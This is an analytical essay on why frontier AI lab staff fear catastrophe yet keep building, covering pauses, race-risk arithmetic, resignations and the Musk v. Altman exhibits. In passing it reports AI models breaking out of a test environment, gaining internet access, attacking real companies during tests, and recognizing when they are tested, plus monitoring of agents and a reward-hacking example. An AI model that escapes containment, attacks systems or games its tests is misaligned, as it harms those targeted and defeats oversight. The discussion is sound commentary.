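Employees were also involved in that decision because safety staff help design and run such tests. A researcher who turns a worry into a test that a model must pass may achieve more than one who signs a petition. This works only for dangers that a test can detect, and detection is harder when models recognize that they are being tested.

In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. When work resumed, frontier training no longer had live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On October 29, the House Democrats urged OpenAI to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place, although by OpenAI's account the pause had ended four weeks earlier. They may have meant the remaining restrictions.

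The August pause is harder to explain. OpenAI announced it on August 18, about four weeks after disclosing the break-in and three weeks after hundreds of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Korbak and colleagues count 394 eventual signers at OpenAI. The petition may not have caused the pause, since the break-in could have frightened both staff and executives and led to each separately.

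Monitoring offers the best comparison between pressure from employees and pressure from an incident, because both gave OpenAI reason to make the same change. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July attack. Yet when METR and Redwood began testing OpenAI's system for watching its agents, the company still wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). After the attack, OpenAI began monitoring every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that such monitoring would have given early warning of the attack.

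If the reports are right, the employees correctly identified an expensive problem, and the company fixed it only after it had caused damage. The warnings may still have helped, since a company can probably fix a problem faster if it has already heard about it. This is only one case, and reporters were more likely to hear about it because it went badly.

Staff pressure seems to have worked best on the exit agreements. Kokotajlo was asking OpenAI to drop a contract term that the company found embarrassing to defend and could give up without losing much. A company loses far more by delaying a model, and employees who want a delay have to convince executives that the danger is real.

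Anthropic's decision is the most ambiguous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

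Outsiders can't easily tell whether employees pressured or persuaded Amodei, or whether he would have made the same decision anyway. His announcement came less than a week after the Axios article, and about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Amodei had also signed the statement and had been arguing publicly for a slower pace since September. The article can't have caused the delays to pretraining, because Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills about them before it appeared.

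The six-week delay may also achieve less than its length suggests. AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is probably partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals kept working.

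Postponing dangerous capabilities was only one aim of the six-week delay. The time could also be useful if Anthropic's staff spend it fixing security problems before a more capable model exists, but six weeks looks short for that, since Christiano expects the repairs to take much longer.

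## If they believe the danger is real, why do they keep building?

Many people at frontier AI companies say they keep building because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. That can be a good reason, but only if their company is much safer than its rivals, has a real chance of leading them, and doesn't speed up the race much by taking part. Nobody can measure these conditions well. Staff also say that safety research needs the strongest models, that insiders can influence decisions, that AI's benefits justify some risk, and that one company can't slow the race alone.

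Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that developers keep building despite the danger partly because of commercial incentives, as well as the fear of irresponsible rivals.

### "Someone worse would build it"

Dario Amodei makes this argument for Anthropic as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that a company that builds AI carefully, and gets others to copy its precautions, can make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist. Whether that is true depends on four quantities:

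- q, the chance that the careful company leads
- r_L, the risk of catastrophe if it does
- r_R, the risk if a rival leads instead
- d, the extra risk the company adds by speeding up the race

If the careful company stays out, a rival leads and the risk is r_R. If it takes part, it has a probability q of leading, in which case the risk is r_L, but taking part also adds a risk d. The total risk is then q × r_L + (1 − q) × r_R + d. Taking part lowers the total risk only if q(r_R − r_L) is greater than d.

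The numbers in this table are invented, and r_R is 20% throughout.

| What the careful company does | q | r_L | d | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | | | | 20% |
| Takes part and speeds up the race a little | 0.4 | 12% | 2% | 18.8% |
| Takes part and speeds it up more | 0.4 | 12% | 5% | 21.8% |
| Takes part but is less careful than it thinks | 0.4 | 16% | 2% | 20.4% |
| Races harder and cuts corners | 0.6 | 16% | 3% | 20.6% |

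In the second row, the company has a 40% chance of leading and would lower the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points if it did, so on average it lowers the risk by 3.2 points. Speeding up the race adds 2 points, which still leaves the world slightly safer. If speeding up the race adds 5 points, the same company makes a catastrophe more likely.

The last row is the most troubling, because the company has improved its chance of leading and still made things worse. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how that could happen. People who think their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so they find it easier to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in the summer of 2026, grew disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would risk falling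 behind.

The formula leaves out one benefit that Amodei considers important. He argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by making rivals compete on safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which usually then take more interest in that practice. If this lowered the rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, the average gain in the second row would rise from 3.2 to 4.4 points, which still wouldn't make up for a d of 5 points.

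The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully than leading. A company that chose to follow might therefore keep part of the benefit while speeding up the race less.

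### What evidence is there for each number?

Outsiders can at least compare the companies' current positions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) said in September that Anthropic was winning the race. That suggests a fairly high q, but q is about who leads when AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the lead can change quickly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra in late August. Being ahead also makes it harder for a company to say that it is only keeping up with others.

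The difference in risk between companies is much harder to estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which had broken out of a closed test environment. That decision is some evidence that the company is more careful than it has to be. David Bau writes in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) that the argument about careless rivals had always sounded a little "convenient" to him, but that this decision made the case for self-restraint much clearer. OpenAI has since shelved a model too, so holding one back no longer sets Anthropic apart.

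Anthropic's models have also attacked real companies during tests, though less severely than OpenAI's. Joe Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that this difference is "partly a matter of luck". He also thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. If Evan Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, the company's ordinary good habits may make little difference when the danger is greatest.

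On d, Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable. If so, anyone who judged in the early years that Anthropic did little to speed up the race should re-estimate d.

The AI Futures Project's low estimate for the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't show that d is small, because Anthropic delayed only one training run. The estimate doesn't measure how much slower AI would have advanced if the company had never existed. The same analysis, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), finds a larger effect from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. If the waits continued, they would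 delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

These estimates come from a model of a process nobody has seen. I would not trust anyone's value for d to within a factor of two, and in the table, changing d by a factor of two and a half is enough to reverse the answer.

### Why every company can think it is the careful one

In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed minimizing existential risk by building friendly AGI. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic because OpenAI's leaders didn't seem to take the risks seriously enough, as he explained at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. So people who wanted a more careful company have already created another competitor.

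OpenAI and Anthropic now both justify their speed by calling their rivals more dangerous, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. At most one of the two companies can be right that the other is more dangerous.

Staff can easily come to hold this belief sincerely. They know their own company's precautions in detail, but often learn about a rival's from news of its failures. They also tend to join the company they trust most. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design Claude's character, wrote that he felt more comfortable working there than at some of its competitors.

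The mistake gets worse when several companies make it. Suppose two companies each put their own risk at 12% and everyone else's at 20%, when the true figure is 20% for all. If q is 0.4 and d is 2 points, each company believes it is lowering the total risk by 1.2 points when it is actually raising it by 2.

### Access, influence and benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act in the world. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

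This is a good reason for safety researchers to want access to strong models, but a weaker reason to build stronger ones. If researchers still have so much to learn from today's models, they could study them for longer before building the next ones, and Amodei wants to slow down partly for this reason. Researchers may not need to work for a lab either. Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and Benton left its safety team to join METR, which provides such evaluators.

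In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a post about leaving a large charitable funder, Carlsmith emphasizes the influence a frontier company can have. He lists things it is unusually able to do, such as demonstrating frightening behavior in its models, setting a good example for the industry and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of any plan that relies on the company to do these things when they would seriously damage its business.

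According to the Chinese account of the New York Magazine interviews, some former employees complained that leaders listened carefully and promised changes but then didn't act. People who quit may not be typical, but their complaint suggests that employees can be heard without having influence.

The benefits of AI matter to Amodei personally. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay could be fatal for someone who is ill now.

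Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the benefits alone don't justify the current risk of developing superintelligence. He weighs the two in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published in March 2026. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it for people alive today if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks each year of delay could easily do that, at least for the first few years.

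This calculation assumes that everyone waits and that researchers use the time well. Waiting also becomes less worthwhile once the easy safety improvements have been made, and Carlsmith cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people alive today would generally gain only from fairly short delays. But Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the medical benefits are a reason to avoid a very long pause, but not to hurry now. Carlsmith concludes that the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway.

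### Pay, status, friends and habit

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in the company, although he recognized they could bias him. He wanted to be able to give money away, but he also listed freedom, security, helping his family and perhaps having children. He said he might give up the shares later.

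Another Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their decisions. They thought they were biased instead by the people around them, their stable, high-status job, and the pleasure of being "in the know". A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, which is as true of friendships as of money. Someone who decides that their company is doing harm may have to tell their closest friends there that they are doing harm too.

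Habit is a harder reason to document, but a person who spends the day fixing a training run may not often ask whether the training should happen. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, said the work had at first felt much like other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but it seemed possible to leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others.

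These motives don't show that the argument about careless rivals is wrong, but they matter because the argument depends on guesses, and small biases in several guesses can add up. Suppose someone's unbiased guesses are 0.3 for q, 14% for the company's own risk and 20% for its rivals' risk. The gain is 1.8 points, which is less than a d of 2 points, so the company should stay out. Loyalty could shift the first two guesses to 0.4 and 12% without the person feeling dishonest, and the gain would then be 3.2 points, so the company should take part.

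### Can one company slow down alone?

Leo Gao of OpenAI likened the coming acceleration of AI to an out-of-control nuclear chain reaction. He thinks humanity can survive only by coordinating a slowdown, Axios reported. Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* commonly argue that a company that slows down alone will fall behind.

Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each of them wants to cooperate as long as the others do. He gives an example with two countries:

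| Who rushes to build superintelligence | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Your country builds it first | 50% |
| The other country builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the other side rushes, you have reason to rush too, because the risk is lower if you win. But if the other side holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth that. So neither side needs to be forced to hold back, but each has to trust that the other will.

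Expecting a rival to race can therefore help cause a race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If Chinese officials believe the same about Americans, both countries may race even though both would prefer not to. But Carlsmith points out that the comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side may rush regardless of what others do. Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of talk about AI doom suggests that Meta might be such a competitor.

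A company acting alone can still use its lead, if it has one, to work on safety. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and it gives the company only as much time as the lead is long. The company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, but its rivals will continue. Carlsmith therefore wants restraint that binds everyone, and he is fairly optimistic that national laws could achieve this among companies in one country. A regulator could require evidence that a model is safe before a company takes the next step, much as aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator. The companies wouldn't have to merge or share their secrets.

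International agreements are harder because countries can hide research more easily than large data centers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent this for at least a few years, but has serious doubts about preventing it for decades. He also worries that whoever enforces a pause could gain dangerous power, or that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

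Lifland wants to go further. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build AI safely, because a coordinated slowdown among American companies might provide one or two years but not ten.

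Companies that say only common rules can solve the problem should at least not oppose such rules. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused tech companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company might have good objections to a particular bill, but if it helps block rules, it can't use their absence as an excuse to keep building.

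### Should they leave?

Coxon urged other researchers not to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". It isn't obvious that safety staff should leave. If the most worried people all resign, the company will keep building with people who worry less, and r_L may rise. Marks stays because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Carlsmith thinks it can be right to work at a company that does more harm than good, as long as your own work does good.

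Staying is harder to defend for people whose job is to make models more capable. They can't easily say that their work is needed for safety, and it contributes directly to the danger. They might still influence colleagues or help a safer company to lead. They might also say that the company would soon replace them, though that is less convincing for the few people with rare skills.

The same question applies to whole companies. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the usual reasoning ignores how a pause would affect the rest of the world. Other companies might follow, or governments might finally act. A similar post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, imagines the world's reaction. Its writer says in the comments that a pause would have a huge impact, but accepts that it is debatable whether pausing would be better than winning the race.

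Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking for himself, said he would stop building if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of harmful goals. If nobody could tell what its goals were, his decision would probably depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies that the danger was serious, or whether they would laugh and carry on. He said he couldn't name a test result that would settle the question.

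Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely. That condition is hard to meet, because a company could keep believing safe AI is possible while having no idea how to build it in time. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if nobody else does. In 2025 he wrote that he wished he were more confident that it would.

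## Do they mean it?

Most of the researchers who say they fear losing control of AI probably do. Several founders of AI companies wrote about the danger before they had a company to promote, and some employees have given up money because of it. The companies are harder to judge. They have sometimes accepted a disadvantage to be cautious, but Anthropic also withdrew its best-known safety promise because its rivals were racing ahead.

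### The posts of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but raced anyway, because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

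Coxon didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He thought the work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

Coxon's most disputed claim was about his colleagues. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He was accusing AI companies' leaders of playing down the danger in public, whereas critics usually suspect the companies of exaggerating it.

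Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, who also worked on safety there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

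Hubinger confirmed a weaker claim than Coxon had made. Coxon's claim ran to the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. No one said how many people "we" or "AI developers" included.

The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. Many journalists were less impressed. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public frightened without saying what anyone should do. Gizmodo called his message "not-at-all breaking news", and Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

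Hubinger's reply caused as much argument as the resignation. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely saw the reply as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

### Four explanations for the warnings

The simplest explanation is that insiders mean what they say. Axios' journalists lean toward this explanation because they talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked". The journalists also concede that warnings this vague are impossible to check.

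Fortune (2026) reported that skeptics regard talk of a threat to humanity as part of a marketing push to make AI products seem all-powerful. A company about to sell shares would benefit from that impression.

Some critics also say the companies want regulation that suits them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, that is, to get rules that protect it from competition. One commenter on a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport thought the big labs want rules that keep newcomers out. Another replied that the cost of computing power already does that. A third answered that anyone with money can buy chips, but a smaller company would struggle to pay for lawyers who specialize in AI rules.

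The last explanation is group conformity, in which people believe in the danger because everyone around them does. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport is scathing about Anthropic but doesn't think its staff are pretending. He guesses that they share an ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. Lichtenberg describes a more ordinary mechanism, the information cascade. Once enough people have visibly endorsed a belief, newcomers may reasonably copy them instead of relying on their own judgment, even if the first few had little evidence.

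These explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What insiders should say in private | What they should have said before there was money | What they should do when caution is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | At least as much fear as in public | Similar warnings | Some should pay the price |
| Marketing | Less fear than in public | Little about danger | Choose the money |
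| Favorable regulation | Rules are a way to hold back rivals | Little about rules | Support rules that hurt others and resist their own |
| Group conformity | As much fear as in public | Warnings only if their friends were worried | Some should pay, especially if colleagues approve |

People can conform and still be completely sincere, so private records can't rule out conformity. Someone can also fear AI and see that the fear is good for business.

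### What the founders wrote in private

The best private records come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The exhibits include years of messages among people who were founding a company to build AI, even though the judge told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

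In May 2015, about seven months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Both emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

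That October, Altman suggested that he and Musk start a safety board, whose approval would be a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous (The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026)). In November he wanted to put a similar rule into the lab's bylaws and mention it in researchers' contracts.

Altman had no AI product to advertise and no public audience for these emails, which counts against the marketing explanation. But he wanted money from Musk, who was already afraid of AI, so talking about safety was also a good way to win him over. That makes the emails less reliable evidence of Altman's beliefs than private messages that ask for nothing.

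Musk's own emails are more convincing, since he was the one being asked to pay. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". He eventually gave about $38 million, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). A PC Gamer writer who read all the case documents concluded that Musk seemed sincere about OpenAI's mission at the time.

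Musk's fear was largely about who would control AI. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had the same fear about Musk. They wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could let him become a dictator. These emails are good evidence that the founders really feared concentrated power, but weaker evidence that they expected AI to escape everyone's control.

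Sutskever came closer to that in January 2016. Musk had forwarded an email, which The Verge attributes to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, arguing that OpenAI's plan to publish its work was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever partly agreed that if AI suddenly improved very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But he also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". He was worried about both safety and the company's image, and there is no reason to think either worry was fake.

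In 2017, Brockman asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer grilled him about that line at the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports, but Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission had always been his first goal. The journal shows that he wanted to be rich, but it doesn't rule out other motives.

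There is also a little evidence about regulation. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that their lab would "aggressively support all regulation". OpenAI didn't exist yet, so it had no market position for rules to protect. A month later, he advised holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was running, when he could release it with a message saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was clearly planning the publicity, but he seems to have wanted rules before they could have benefited him much.

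None of these messages is a test of Coxon's claim that executives in 2026 are more frightened than they admit. The exhibits are mostly about a decade old, and many were submitted by one side's lawyers. The only evidence from recent years is accounts by journalists and by colleagues like Marks, and executives may be trying to shape a story even when they talk to a journalist in confidence.

The trial did give reasons to be careful about trusting Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" (RTÉ). Natasha McCauley, a former director, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" on the stand. If Sutskever and McCauley are right, there is as much reason to doubt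 Altman's reassurances as his warnings.

Musk's commitment to safety also came into question. OpenAI's chief futurist testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for doubting it in front of the whole company (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field "despite these risks".

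### What they wrote before there was money in it

Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He co-founded DeepMind two years later. In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for this century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind was then a small startup, and Google didn't buy it until 2014. Few investors in 2008 would have paid more for a company because its founder feared superintelligence, so marketing is a poor explanation for what Legg wrote.

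Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ran a startup investment firm at the time and had not yet written to Musk about a lab. That June he joked in public that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He evidently had both the fear and the ambition from the start.

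Altman's later statements are harder to interpret. Just before OpenAI's board briefly fired him in November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. His long September 2024 essay about the age of AI didn't mention extinction. Yet in September 2026, he and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was entering a frightening phase.

He toned down his warnings during years when OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, which is strange if fear was simply his sales pitch. But he might have used fear to get the company started, dropped it when customers and regulators began to matter, and picked it up again before a share sale. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit him changing his mind twice, the second time because OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company.

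In 2016, as a researcher at Google, Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper with Paul Christiano and others about accidents that AI might cause. One example, of what is called reward hacking, was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. They argued that people could discuss such problems usefully without bringing in extreme scenarios about superintelligence. So Amodei was worried about reward hacking long before he had a company to promote. The paper doesn't show that he already expected a catastrophe. He has since put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

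Early statements are weaker evidence against the conformity explanation, because many of these people were reading the same things, and members of a small circle can alarm one another without a financial motive. Altman's 2015 post recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Musk had also praised.

Some executives who also profit from excitement about AI have said they are not worried, which is evidence against the marketing explanation. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, said the same year that he had never worried about the technology. If talk of extinction were an obvious way to sell AI, they would have had good reason to join in.

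Defenders of the marketing explanation can reply that a young company needs to stand out more than Microsoft does. This argument is strongest for Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the responsible lab, because people who find the technology frightening have more reason to choose a careful supplier.

### What has it cost them?

An act is a costly signal if someone who didn't believe the claim would lose a lot by doing it. Coxon's resignation is one, though he gave up less than it first appears.

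Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares begin to vest, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening talk raises the value of the whole industry, as in the marketing explanation. If his criticism puts investors off, he would lose money again, because he was at least as hard on OpenAI as on Anthropic. He also became famous overnight and started giving interviews, and some people would value that attention more than shares.

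A resignation like this should still change our minds more than a warning from a chief executive. We can illustrate why with invented numbers. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a speaker really believes AI could cause a catastrophe. We then ask how likely they would be to act as they did if they believed it, and how likely if they didn't.

| What the person does | Chance if they believe it | Chance if they don't | Our new estimate that they believe it |
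|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public as chief executive | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Resigns, warns the public and loses shares | 2% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Does the same, but keeps other shares and gains fame | 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
| Doesn't resign in this way | 98% | 99.8% | Just under 50% |

The new estimate in the first row assumes a hypothetical group of 100 chief executives, 50 of whom believe in the danger. Forty of the believers and 25 of the others issue warnings, so 40 of the 65 who warn, or 62%, are sincere. A warning is weak evidence of belief because issuing one also makes sense for an unworried chief executive if it makes the product sound powerful.

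Very few believers quit, but they are still much more likely to quit than unbelievers. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 10 to 1 in the second row and 1.6 to 1 in the first. Most believers don't resign, so staying is almost no evidence of insincerity, whatever one thinks of people's reasons for staying.

A resignation is much better evidence of what the person resigning believes than of what their colleagues believe. If only 50 of a company's 5,000 employees fear a catastrophe, and 2% of those 50 resign in protest, we should expect one resignation. Coxon can report what his colleagues believe, but his testimony needs support from other witnesses.

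Hubinger and Marks gave him some of that support. They kept their jobs and shares, so they gave up less than he did, and Anthropic seems to tolerate this kind of talk. However, their statements were unusually bad advertising. A marketer might call a product dangerously powerful, but would normally add that the company has it under control. Hubinger said his company had no plan, which someone is much more likely to say if they believe it. His exact figure may mean less than it seems to, since Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

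We should give much less weight to warnings in the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI must publish before selling shares to the public. Nolan explains that US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors in these documents, possibly including existential ones. A company that mentions extinction in such a document may only be protecting itself from lawsuits.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his shares at risk by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement, gave stronger evidence of sincerity than Coxon did, because he had more to lose and far less publicity to gain. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI after it dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she saw no similar role for herself there. Her departure shows that she cared about the work more than about staying, but she gave up less than Coxon because OpenAI had already taken away the job she wanted.

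Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His stake is now worth about $7 billion, but he couldn't have counted on that when he joined a nonprofit. The choice suggests that he believed in OpenAI's mission, though it is weaker evidence that he feared AI, since people also take pay cuts for exciting work.

Altman told Musk in 2018 that he planned to take no shares in OpenAI, saying "I'm not doing this for the money anyway". This was a real sacrifice, but Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman does have a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion (Axios). Someone without shares can also still want to be the person who builds AGI. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and why the title of chief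 executive mattered so much to him.

Hubinger, Marks, Coxon and Legg all seem sincere. Amodei probably is too, because his concern about control is older than his company, though he has strong reasons to believe that Anthropic is part of the solution. Musk seems to have been frightened in 2015, but his fear has been hard to separate from his wish to be in charge. Altman was probably sincere in 2015, but his public statements since then are poor evidence either way.

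### Companies are a separate question

A company can employ hundreds of frightened people and still act as though nothing were wrong, because investors and competitors also influence what it does. The useful test of its sincerity is whether it accepts a loss to act on its own warnings.

Anthropic set itself such a test in 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

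Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. One executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor). The new policy allows more flexible responses and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, so it didn't break a contract. But the pledge had impressed people because Anthropic seemed likely to keep it even when doing so required sacrifices.

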